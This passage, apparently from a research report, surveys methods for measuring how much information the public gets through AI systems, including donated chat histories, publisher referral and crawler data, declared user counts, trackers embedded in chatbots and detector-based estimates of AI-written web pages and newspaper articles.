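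Whether an AI system searches the web depends as much on the model as on the question. Amani and colleagues took 1,000 opening messages from ChatGPT users, half of which had originally led to a search, and sent them to four current models. GPT-5.3 searched in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. Claude searched far less often in the chats its users donated, presumably because they asked different things, often of older models with different instructions. A company could therefore change where millions of answers come from by updating a model, and a survey of users would not detect the change.

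Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. Ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Between 14% and 53% of the claims in ChatGPT's, Claude's and Grok's answers matched a page that the assistant had found but not cited, so citations don't fully show where the information came from.

### Who agrees to donate

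*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how donors drop out. The team looked for experienced Prolific workers who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and used it every week. Of 4,600 people who answered the entry questions, 2,884 qualified, and 767 of those (27%) completed the study and donated their histories. Months later the team asked the 767 for a second file, their record of past Prolific studies, and received 425, of which 408 were usable.

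A donation rate of about a quarter seems to be normal. *Can't get enough data?* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers ask for data at the end of a survey, typically no more than 25% of people donate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of German Facebook users in which about 80% said they were willing but only a third of those donated, or about 27% of everyone asked. So the people who don't donate include many who agreed and then gave up, perhaps because the export was too much trouble.

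Entry rules also exclude lighter users, which makes donors look like heavier users than they would otherwise. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations, but the median donor in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had 60, so more than half of that sample would not have qualified. Even so, among Sehgal and colleagues' 767 donors, who also had to be regular users, the median donor had only about one conversation every four days.

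Donated histories overstate how much the average person uses an assistant, so multiplying their averages by a country's number of users would give far too high a total. It is less clear which topics they overrepresent. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated chats from Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, with survey respondents who did not. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and told the chatbot more about themselves. If ChatGPT donors are similar, their histories would overrepresent personal subjects such as health.

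Sehgal and colleagues found that people who sent the second file used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. But everyone they compared had already donated once, so the result is not evidence about the 2,117 eligible people who never donated.

Ordinary weighting won't do much to correct for differences between people who donate and people who refuse. In *Data Donation Studies*, Hase lists privacy concerns and digital skills among the factors that affect donation and describes the evidence on age, education and similar traits as mixed. The companion study used a better correction, estimating each respondent's chance of donating from their survey answers and adjusting the results accordingly. This only works if the researchers also survey the people who refuse, and ask about the factors that affect donation.

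### Survey answers written by AI

Sehgal and colleagues used both files to measure how often people get AI to help with paid online studies, which include many surveys. They compared the start and finish times of 712,930 Prolific submissions with the times of the same workers' ChatGPT messages. In 12,564 cases, the worker had written to ChatGPT during the study. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer, and the team checked 100 of these judgements by hand.

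ChatGPT helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1%, and the rate did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of the assisted submissions included AI content about things like the worker's own attitudes or preferences, which is the most harmful kind of help for a survey.

In a survey of 1,000 such workers, about ten would get help from ChatGPT, which is a small problem compared with recruitment and question wording. It could still distort an answer that only 1% of people give. The true rate may be higher, since three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the team didn't have. But it may be lower among Prolific workers generally, many of whom use ChatGPT less.

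The same study is also a rare check on self-reported AI use. The histories showed that 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI on one. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users resembled the 408, at least 43% of those asked (0.63 × 0.68) should have said yes.

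Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain the gap. The team gave other respondents a list of statements and asked only how many were true. Some lists included the statement about using AI, so the difference in average counts estimates how many people it applied to without anyone having to admit it individually. The result was 14%, not a meaningful difference from 11%. Forgetting is a more likely explanation, since the 408 had made about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who asked ChatGPT for help twice in three years may not remember. The 68% is probably too high as well, because with so many submissions, a few classifier mistakes would be enough to mark a worker as having used AI. Even so, a survey that asks whether people have ever used AI for something can miss a lot of occasional use.

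### Deleted chats, other people's secrets and cost

A donated file contains only what the user has kept. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), 6 of 18 women who had asked AI about sexual and reproductive health had deleted conversations, for privacy or to tidy up. ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, are most likely missing too.

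Suppose 10 of a person's 100 conversations are about health, and she deletes 3 of those and 5% of the other 90 before donating. Health then makes up 7 of the remaining 92.5, or 7.6%, instead of 10%. Researchers can't correct for this without knowing what was deleted. If donors delete conversations within the donation tool, the tool could at least record how many.

Donated chats also contain private information about other people. Karnam and colleagues found details about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's health paper, 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations were about a dependent, such as a child. Those people never agreed to take part, and their health details stay in the data even after their names are removed. Karnam and colleagues keep their data on secure servers, share it with nobody and will delete it within three years of finishing. This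 protects the people in the conversations but prevents other researchers from checking the results.

Paying donors is a small part of the cost. Payments to 300 donors at $12 each come to $3,600 before Prolific's fees. Researchers also have to build the upload site, store sensitive data safely and rewrite their software when a company changes its export format, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a continuing burden.

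A representative sample would cost much more, but it would improve this method more than any other change. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of 5,119 adults said they used chatbots. If a quarter of those users donated, one survey would yield about 630 histories. Researchers would also have the survey answers of everyone who refused, so they could measure the bias instead of guessing at it.

### Recording the screen

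Chat histories leave out AI summaries in search results, and a ChatGPT export leaves out every other assistant. A screen recording captures all of these. In screenomics, a method from Stanford University, people install software that takes a screenshot every five seconds while they use their phone. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026) reports on 145 people who did this for a year and produced 111 million images, or about three hours of phone use per person per day.

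That study was about mood, but the same images could show how often an AI answer was on the screen and for how long. The median AI summary in Pew's browsing data had 67 words, which takes about 17 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so reading it would produce three or four screenshots. Scrolling past it in two seconds would produce at most one, and usually none. Researchers could use the screenshots to distinguish reading from exposure better than they can with a browsing meter, though someone who looked away while the answer was on the screen would still appear to be reading carefully.

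A set of 111 million images is too large to sort by hand. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) used software to turn 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people into 359,219 short descriptions of what they were doing. Recognising the box around an AI summary should be easier, but an AI-written web page looks like any other page in a screenshot.

CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, uses a much less intrusive method. Its interviewers ask people to share their screens and walk through past chatbot conversations, including ones about the news. This is useful for studying why people ask what they do, but participants choose what to show.

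Full screen capture records bank balances, private messages and photographs along with the AI answers, so the people who accept it are probably even less typical than those who donate their chats. Screen capture also misses spoken answers. Software on the phone could reduce the intrusion by finding the AI answers, sending only their text and how long they were on screen, and deleting everything else.

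## Referral traffic, crawler records and declared user numbers

Several measures of AI use don't require users' cooperation. Publishers know how many readers arrive from ChatGPT, website operators can log the AI bots that request their pages, analytics firms sell estimates of any site's traffic, and AI companies announce how many users they have. These numbers are cheap to obtain, and some change daily. But they measure clicks, bot requests and logins, not how often people get information, and the ratio between the two is usually unknown.

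### Readers who click

When someone follows a link from one site to another, the browser usually sends the name of the first site to the second, whose analytics software records a referral. The publisher and any analytics company it hires hold this record. One such company, Chartbeat, tracks more than 50 billion pageviews a month for media organisations in over 70 countries.

Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that less than 1% of pageviews come from chatbots, although the number from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year.

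Referral figures are a poor measure of how many people get information from ChatGPT, because a reader who is satisfied with the answer has no reason to click a link. Shi and colleagues found that 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT on a home computer had no recorded referral from it in ten months, compared with 9.6% for Google.

A publisher can't reliably estimate how often people used ChatGPT by multiplying its visits from the assistant by a fixed factor, because the same panel data give two very different factors. A referral accompanied 5.4% of sessions, which suggests about 19 sessions for every one that reaches a website. But the panel also recorded 168,111 visits from ChatGPT and 409,133 sessions, or one visit for every 2.4 sessions. Both figures can be right only if sessions with a click produced nearly eight visits each, or if the panel missed many of the sessions that visits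 came from. The second explanation seems likelier, since the researchers say their record of conversations is incomplete. Depending on the factor used, 100 visits from ChatGPT could represent about 240 sessions or 1,850.

Referral traffic to news publishers is also a poor measure of how much information people get through AI systems. Ad-supported sites, which include most news sites, had a share of ChatGPT's referrals 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, while reference sites had a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

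Some visits from assistants also arrive unlabelled. Links opened from phone apps, emails and messages often carry no referrer, and Chartbeat groups these visits as "dark social". Their share of traffic rose from about 7% in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. If one in ten of them came from an assistant's app, those visits would make up 1% of all traffic, more than Chartbeat can trace to chatbots.

### Fewer readers from Google

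Visits from search have fallen much more than visits from assistants have risen. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports Chartbeat data showing that drop across hundreds of publishers between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep as the drop the year before. These data do not show how many of the missing visits were replaced by answers from AI summaries.

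AI summaries surely caused some of the 40% fall. In the field experiment described earlier, they cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. If that is their effect on searches that produce a summary, then going from no summaries to summaries on every search within a year would cut clicks by only 38%. The actual increase in summaries was smaller, because Google already showed many in July 2025 and turns them off for many breaking stories. So unless summaries now deter clicks far more than they did in the experiment, something else must explain part of the fall, such as changes in how Google ranks news sites or people searching for less news.

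The size of the fall also depends on which publishers are in the sample. Chartbeat found that small sites lost 60% of their search traffic and large ones lost 22%. Total pageviews on its network fell only about 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Chartbeat attributes to ordinary variation after a year full of elections.

A fall in search's share of pageviews doesn't prove that search sent fewer readers, as Southern (2026) warns in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. If a site gets 15 of its 100 pageviews from search and its newsletter then brings in another 25, search's share falls to 12% (15 ÷ 125) even though search still brings in 15. The share also varies widely by region, so a figure for North American publishers can't be applied to the whole world. In Africa, it rose from 41% to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land.

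A lost click hurts a publisher whatever caused it, but many AI answers don't take clicks from publishers. Someone who asks Gemini how to convert ounces to grams, for example, would not have opened a newspaper site otherwise.

### Bots that fetch pages

A website's server can log every request for a page, recording the time, the sender's internet address and the name under which the visiting program identifies itself. The site's operator holds this log, as do companies it pays to deliver its pages or block attacks.

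AI companies use some bots to copy pages in bulk as training material for future models, and others to fetch a page that an assistant needs to answer someone's question. OpenAI, for example, uses the name GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User for fetches triggered by a user's request. Only the second kind is connected to a person wanting information at that moment. A count that combines them could jump when a company starts collecting data for a new model, even if people were asking its assistant no more questions than before.

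Even fetches made for users don't correspond one-to-one with answers. The donated histories that Amani and colleagues studied contained an average of 28 search results for each ChatGPT answer that involved a search, so one question could set off many fetches. A question could also set off none, because an assistant can use the extracts in the search results or a copy it stored earlier, and most ChatGPT answers involve no web search.

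Publishers mostly use these logs to compare how many pages bots fetch with how many readers they send back. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a February 2025 finding by TollBit, a marketplace where publishers deal with AI firms, that AI search bots drove 95.7% less click-through traffic than Google searches, or about four clicks for every 100 from Google. TollBit has a commercial interest in this comparison because its business depends on publishers wanting payment for access. The figure may well be right, but it measures the traffic publishers get in return for their pages. Converting it into a number of answers would require knowing how many fetches an answer takes.

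The logs of large publishers have another gap, because many use a file called robots.txt to ask AI bots to stay away. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of the top publishers they studied had blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023. A newspaper that does this may record hardly any fetches even while assistants tell people about its scoops using other sites' coverage.

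### Traffic estimates for sale

Companies such as Similarweb and Semrush sell traffic figures for websites they don't run. They don't publish their full methods, but in outline they collect browsing records from samples of users, obtain true visitor counts from some sites, and fit a statistical model that predicts visits to the rest. The resulting figures are predictions, though they look like counts, and they have many of the same problems as metered panels.

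Zhao and Berman took Similarweb's daily traffic estimates for 30 newspaper sites, removed weekly and seasonal patterns, and ran an algorithm that looks for dates when the average level shifted. It found a drop in early 2023. Visits from search, based on Semrush data, stayed stable until Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and changed its ranking system that August, and then fell too. Because the two changes came so close together, the dates alone can't separate their effects.

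The researchers also compared publishers that had just blocked AI crawlers with publishers that had not done so yet or never did, and found that blocking reduced estimated weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks. Similarweb may have been counting some of the bots as visitors, which could have explained the fall, so they repeated the analysis with Comscore's household panel. They again found a fall of about 7%, though with much more uncertainty.

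Traffic estimates are more trustworthy when they track changes within the same site. If Similarweb overstates a newspaper's traffic by 30% every day, a 7% fall still appears as a 7% fall. This doesn't hold for comparisons between a newspaper and ChatGPT, because much of ChatGPT's use happens in an app and the errors for the two are likely to differ.

Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, chart Similarweb estimates of visits to top news sites in the United States, which fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Because November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, comparing two Augusts would be more informative.

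Sometimes the estimates disagree with other evidence. *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (Jarboe, 2026) reports Similarweb data in which 95% of clicks out of ChatGPT go to a handful of sites, but Shi and colleagues found the clicks widely spread. They squared each site's share of the clicks and added up the squares, with a small adjustment for the number of sites, so that a score of 1 means a single site gets every click. Ten sites splitting 95% of the clicks would score at least 0.09, but the researchers got 0.0055. They had left out sign-in pages, search engines and technical services, which Similarweb may have included. The two findings would lead a publisher to opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT is worth its attention.

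Separating AI use for information from other AI use is harder still. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a regular report on AI usage whose compilers stopped comparing AI with search engines because they could no longer reliably tell which AI use was search. The report's 76 billion monthly sessions therefore include an unknown number spent on writing emails, making pictures and fixing code.

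### What a billion users means

OpenAI put the number of people using ChatGPT at more than one billion in August 2026. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Fry, an OpenAI product leader, as saying that the number had reached 1.2 billion by November. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion users a month. The companies hold the records behind these figures and choose how to define a user.

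OpenAI generally counts users by the week, and someone who uses ChatGPT once that week counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The count therefore doesn't show how often people get information from ChatGPT. If half of all requests were for information, the announced 1.2 billion users would get information 1.2 billion times a week if they averaged two requests each, and 24 billion times if they averaged 40. The number of users could even rise while total use fell, if many newcomers tried the service once and regular users cut back. People also use ChatGPT for other purposes. In the spring of 2026, 7.8% of messages involved making, analysing or finding images and other media.

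Google's user count for AI Overviews is an even weaker measure of how much information people get through AI, because people don't choose to use the feature. The count presumably includes anyone whose search produced a summary, whether or not they read it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. This helps the European Commission decide which services face the strictest rules, and in August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Outsiders can compare one period with the next, but the figures count people rather than how much information those people get from a service. They also can't be compared with OpenAI's global figure, which is weekly, because a monthly count includes people who skip most weeks.

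Fry also gave a more relevant figure, that ChatGPT handles about one-fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google. That would give ChatGPT one-sixth, or 17%, of the two services' combined searches. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it made the comparison. According to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, so it leaves out, for example, questions about a word's meaning that ChatGPT answers from memory. Google's total includes searches by people who type "facebook" to reach Facebook, and searches that Google's own AI answers. All three choices make AI's share of look-ups seem smaller than it is.

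The figure also depends on how often ChatGPT searches when answering a question. In Amani and colleagues' test, Claude searched about six times as often as GPT-5.3. If OpenAI made ChatGPT search as often as Claude, its "search volume" could multiply even if people asked no more questions.

### Visits made by agents

The number of visits AI agents make to a website does not show how many people its information reaches. For example, a traveller's agent might check five airlines' websites every six hours for two days and then send one message about a cheaper fare. The airlines would receive 40 requests, and the traveller would get one piece of information. Who records the requests and the message depends on where the agent runs.

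| How the agent reads a page | Site's server log | Site's analytics | The person's own device |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fetches the text from the AI company's servers | A bot, if it gives its name | Usually nothing | No visit |
| It runs a browser on the AI company's servers | A visitor from a data centre | Often one pageview | No visit |
| It controls the browser on the person's computer | An ordinary visitor | One pageview | A visit the person didn't make |

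Analytics data matters most to publishers. Tools like Chartbeat's rely on a small script that runs when a browser loads the page. A bot that fetches only the text never runs the script, but an agent operating a full browser does, so the publisher may count it as a reader. Filters catch some of these visits, but an agent in someone's own browser uses that person's internet connection and logins, so it is very hard to tell from the person.

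In the first two cases, a metered panel would also miss the information the traveller received, unless the meter could read the agent's message. In the third, it would record many pages that the traveller never read. As agents become more common, page counts could therefore rise while people read fewer pages.

### Trackers inside chatbots

Advertising and analytics companies may hold a record of assistant use across rival services. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded all the traffic the browser sent. They searched it for the question, the test user's name and email address, and the address or identifier of the conversation, including scrambled versions of each.

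Fifteen of the 20 sent conversation addresses or identifiers to outside companies, mostly through standard advertising and analytics code that reports whatever page it is on. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text of the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. Some sites leaked the topic in other ways. For example, Kimi, a Chinese assistant, put the question in the page's title, which reached Google's advertising system.

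A tracking company whose code runs on several chatbots and on news sites could, in principle, count a person's conversations with each assistant and compare them with that person's visits to those news sites. No AI company can make this comparison from its own logs. With page titles, the tracking company could also sort some conversations by subject.

The people in such a dataset never agreed to be in it, unlike those who donate chats or install a meter. Eight of the 20 privacy policies described the recipients only in general terms, and the policies of the three chatbots that sent conversation text to Clarity named other companies but not Clarity. Even an identifier may expose a conversation, because anyone who has the conversation's address may be able to open the chat if the address is shareable. An ethics board should refuse a study that buys this data, since the researcher would be studying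 people's questions about pregnancy or debt without their knowledge.

The tracking data would also be incomplete. The researchers tested websites in Chrome, which doesn't block trackers as Safari and Firefox do, and they left out phone apps. Seven of the services offer private chat modes, in which the researchers found no conversation content or user identities reaching outside companies. So the data would miss many of the people who take the most care to keep their questions private.

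## AI-written text on ordinary websites

Someone who never opens a chatbot may still read AI-written text, because a growing number of ordinary web pages contain it. Researchers measure how common it is by running a large sample of pages through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Traffic counts can't show this because they don't record who wrote a page, and surveys can't because readers do no better than chance at recognising AI text.

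### From a web archive to a percentage

Most of these studies take their pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month and publishes each copy. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 of these copies between January 2021 and July 2026, a total of 490,000 pages. They ran the text of each page through Open Pangram, a detector that anyone can download, which scores text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI).

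Pew Research Center counted a page as showing significant signs of AI writing or editing if it scored 0.2 or more, so the total includes pages that a person wrote and AI then edited. It chose 0.2 because the results came close to those of Pangram 3.3, a paid detector from the company that made the scoring tool. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met this threshold.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive and free detector, Open Pangram, and got 23.6% for August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages in every language from 71 snapshots going back to 2019, and also ran the English pages through a second detector, Binoculars. Open Pangram learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars needs no examples because it measures how predictable the wording is to a pair of language models, and AI text tends to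 be more predictable.

Detectors are much better at estimating totals than at judging single pages. Pew ran 62,370 of its pages through both Pangram detectors, which agreed on 96% of them, but most of those were pages that neither detector flagged. Cohen's kappa, a score that discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.61. These two figures imply that both detectors flagged fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. Their totals were still close because each flagged pages that the other did not. Such errors can't cancel out when a detector judges a single writer's work. Visokay and colleagues note that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

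### Testing detectors on old pages

Pages from before ChatGPT are a good test of how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI text. Hardly anyone put AI text on the web before late 2022, so nearly every flag on an older page must be a mistake. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages in the snapshots from 2021 and 2022.

If it still flags 1% of human pages and catches 90% of AI pages, the correction formula from the section on company data gives

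(0.10 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.89 = 10.1%

The correction hardly changes the figure because the two errors nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 pages, the detector wrongly flags about 9 human ones and misses about 10 AI ones. Errors matter more when the flagged share is small. In the first half of 2023, the detector flagged 1.6% of .com pages, or about 0.7% after correction. In 2026, it flagged 0.8% of 669 .gov pages, and all five or so of those flags could be mistakes.

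The assumed 90% is much less certain than the 1%, because there is no archive of web pages known to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI texts in one standard test collection. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a harder test on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated. The paid Pangram detector flagged only 55% of these articles, though it had made no mistakes on a set of curated examples. Humans may have written some of those articles, but the result still suggests that 90% may be too high. Replacing 90% with 72% in the formula raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, and using 55% raises it to about 17%.

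According to *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged only 40% of the medical journal papers whose authors said they had used a language model. Many of those authors may have used it only to polish their English, so the detector didn't necessarily miss AI-written text in the other 60%.

Researchers can also use old pages to set a detector's cut-off. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) adjusted two detectors until each flagged 1% of Wikipedia articles from before GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of new English articles, so probably at least about 4% of them were AI-written.

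The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of page. Visokay and colleagues set their cut-off so that Open Pangram would flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. To check that they were mistakes, the team ran 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram 4, a newer paid detector. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

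### Why the two web estimates disagree

Pew's sample is all English, whereas Visokay and colleagues include every language. Comparing only English pages widens the disagreement, because AI text is more common in English. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English, so the comparable figures are Pew's 10% and their 33%.

Most of the gap comes from what each team counted as a page. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, which excluded 42% of the pages Common Crawl had fetched. Pew scored all pages, including forums and homepages, as Search Engine Journal points out. A homepage with a slogan and a menu adds to Pew's total but will rarely count as AI-written. If 42% of English pages are also too short, and none of those contain AI text, then 32.8% of the longer pages is 19%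 of all English pages.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they dropped the length rule and scored the raw text. They say this range includes Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it, so something else must explain the remaining difference.

The most likely explanation for the difference is the detector's cut-off. The same detector flagged 4.5% of old English-language pages in Visokay and colleagues' study and about 1% in Pew's, so Visokay and colleagues probably used a looser cut-off, which would flag more AI pages as well as more human ones. They also stripped out menus and other clutter before running the detector, while Pew seems to have left them in.

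Error correction explains less of the gap. Pew published the raw share of flagged pages, and correcting it would most likely add zero to three percentage points, unless the detector missed far more AI-written pages than it did in standard tests. Weighting shouldn't explain any of the gap. Visokay and colleagues oversampled the sites that other sites link to most, then weighted the results so that every page counted equally, as every page already does in Pew's simple random sample.

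The higher estimate seems more relevant to what people read, since a page with almost no text gives a reader little information. The rule does drop some useful pages, such as those listing a shop's opening hours.

The higher estimate also depends on an assumption that nobody can check. When a detector flags more pages each year, either AI text is spreading or the detector is making more mistakes on human text, perhaps because people have started writing more like ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Versions of their model that kept this assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead, and the estimate for the latest snapshots fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The published margin of error,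 less than one point either way, doesn't include this uncertainty.

### New pages

These totals include pages from years such as 2009, when no chatbot could have written them. Among pages in Pew's July 2026 sample that were published after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI writing. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, so this figure covers at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages. Blog posts and articles are probably more likely to have dates than product pages are.

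Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, dated each page by when the Internet Archive first saved it. They scored the longest paragraph on each English page if it had at least 100 words, and found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The sample had one page per site, according to Visokay and colleagues, so a dog-walking business counted as much as a national newspaper.

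Graphite, a search marketing firm, ran 55,400 dated English articles and lists from Common Crawl through three detectors. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the share of these articles that were mainly AI-written reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed around half since early 2025.

| Pages in the sample | Date | What counts as AI | Share |
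|---|---|---|---|
| All English pages | July 2026 | Written or substantially edited | 10% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Written or substantially edited | 35% |
| Pages in any language with 500 characters of text | August 2026 | Written or edited | 23.6% |
| The same, English only | August 2026 | Written or edited | 32.8% |
| Newly archived English pages with a 100-word paragraph | Mid-2025 | Written or assisted | 35% |
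| New English articles | Early 2026 | Mainly written | 49.9% |

The two 35% figures support each other less than they seem to. One covers a single period in 2025, and the other covers everything since late 2022, including months when AI text was still rare. All the studies in the table also use some version of Pangram, so any consistent error in Pangram would affect every row.

Pew has some evidence of growth in AI-written text that doesn't depend on a detector. On pages with known dates, em dashes became about twice as frequent between early 2023 and 2026, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Language models overuse both. These increases support the direction of the trend but can't be used to calculate the percentage of text written by AI.

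Graphite's plateau seems to contradict Visokay and colleagues, who found that AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Some rise is expected even if AI's share of new pages stays at half, because those pages are added to an older, human-written web. But a constant share of new pages wouldn't by itself make the overall share rise faster. Either people are publishing many more pages, or AI text is spreading on pages Graphite left out, such as business sites whose owners have had their old text rewritten.

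### Newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online in the summer of 2025. The paid Pangram detector labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human, for a total of 9.1%. False positives can't explain much of that total, because the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, so it is more likely to be an undercount than an overcount.

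The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found AI disclosures in only seven. They also checked facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. AI may not have caused all the extra errors, because newspapers with no time to check facts may also be more likely to use AI.

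The 9.1% is an average of very different rates. Weather reports had the highest rate. At Advance Publications, which discloses some of its AI use, 81% of weather articles showed AI use. Of the articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, 31% showed AI use.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) compares detectors on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. Pangram 4.1 labelled 188 of them as AI. Nothing suggests that these articles represent American news as a whole, so the result does not show that the newspaper figure has doubled in a year.

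### When a person writes and AI edits

An article should count as AI-mediated if a reporter pasted his notes into Claude and published the output, but not if he wrote it himself and only had Claude fix the commas. Much writing falls between these cases, and the cutoff detectors use doesn't match the definition's.

Visokay and colleagues tested AI-text detectors on 258 texts that people had written together with a language model. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%. The Pangram detectors also flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had produced less than a quarter of the text. A count of "AI-written or AI-edited" pages can therefore include pages that people wrote mostly themselves.

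Grading how much of a text appears to be AI-written is better than giving a yes-or-no label. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) splits each book into passages and sorts books by whether a detector flags none of the passages, up to 25%, or more than 25%. These grades are rough because, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) argues, a detector's percentage is its own output and not an established proportion of AI text.

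It is probably most sensible to publish two totals, as Russell and colleagues in effect do. The 5.2% is a reasonable figure for articles whose text AI wrote, and the 9.1% adds articles in which AI wrote only part of the text. Leaving out these mixed articles would miss 43% of the detected AI use in newspapers.

Translation causes the opposite error. If a reporter writes an article in English and AI translates it into Spanish, the Spanish version counts as reaching readers through AI, because they read the AI's words. But when Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate articles into 12 languages, the detector still classified the human-written ones as human. Detector studies must therefore miss a lot of machine translation.

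### Pages and visits

None of these figures measures how much AI-written text people read. Suppose AI wrote 100 of the web's 1,000 pages, and each of those gets one visit while each of the other 900 gets nine. AI text is then 10% of pages but 1.2% of visits (100 of 8,200).

Larger newspapers also use AI in a smaller share of their articles. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. If the large papers had 70% of all article views, and views were spread evenly across the articles in each group, articles with AI use would get about 4% of views (0.7 × 1.7% + 0.3 × 9.3%), less than half their share of all articles.

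Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the web that weights pages by visits. Visokay and colleagues come closest, with a method that weights each site by PageRank, a link-based score that approximates how much time someone clicking at random would spend there. They give no result for it, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The most-linked sites have about 30% of the weight, and AI text appears on 11.6% of their pages. The next group has 10% of the weight and a rate of 13.2%, and the least-linked sites have 21% and a rate of 27.5%. The groups in between have the remaining 38%, with rates between 13.2% and 27.5%. The weighted share of pages with AI text is therefore between 16% and 21%, compared with 23.6% when every page counts equally.

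The share of actual visits could well be lower still, because people return to a few favourite sites far more often than a random clicker would. It could also be higher, since search engines send people to small sites that hardly anyone links to. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login or sites that block its crawler, which excludes most social media. Most social media posts are too short for detectors to score anyway.

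Measuring the share of visits that go to AI-written pages directly requires a list of the pages people opened and the text of each page. Pew Research Center (2025) had both for the March 2025 browsing records described earlier, which covered 1.1 million addresses. It collected data from the pages that April to find out which ones mentioned AI. Running a detector over the same text and weighting each page by its visits would have produced the share. This method would miss pages that only a logged-in user can open, unless the meter saved copies as GESIS Surf does.

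## Combining the sources into one estimate

None of these instruments alone can measure AI's share of the public's information. But they miss different things, so one can often supply data that another lacks.

| Instrument | Records | Misses | Likely error |
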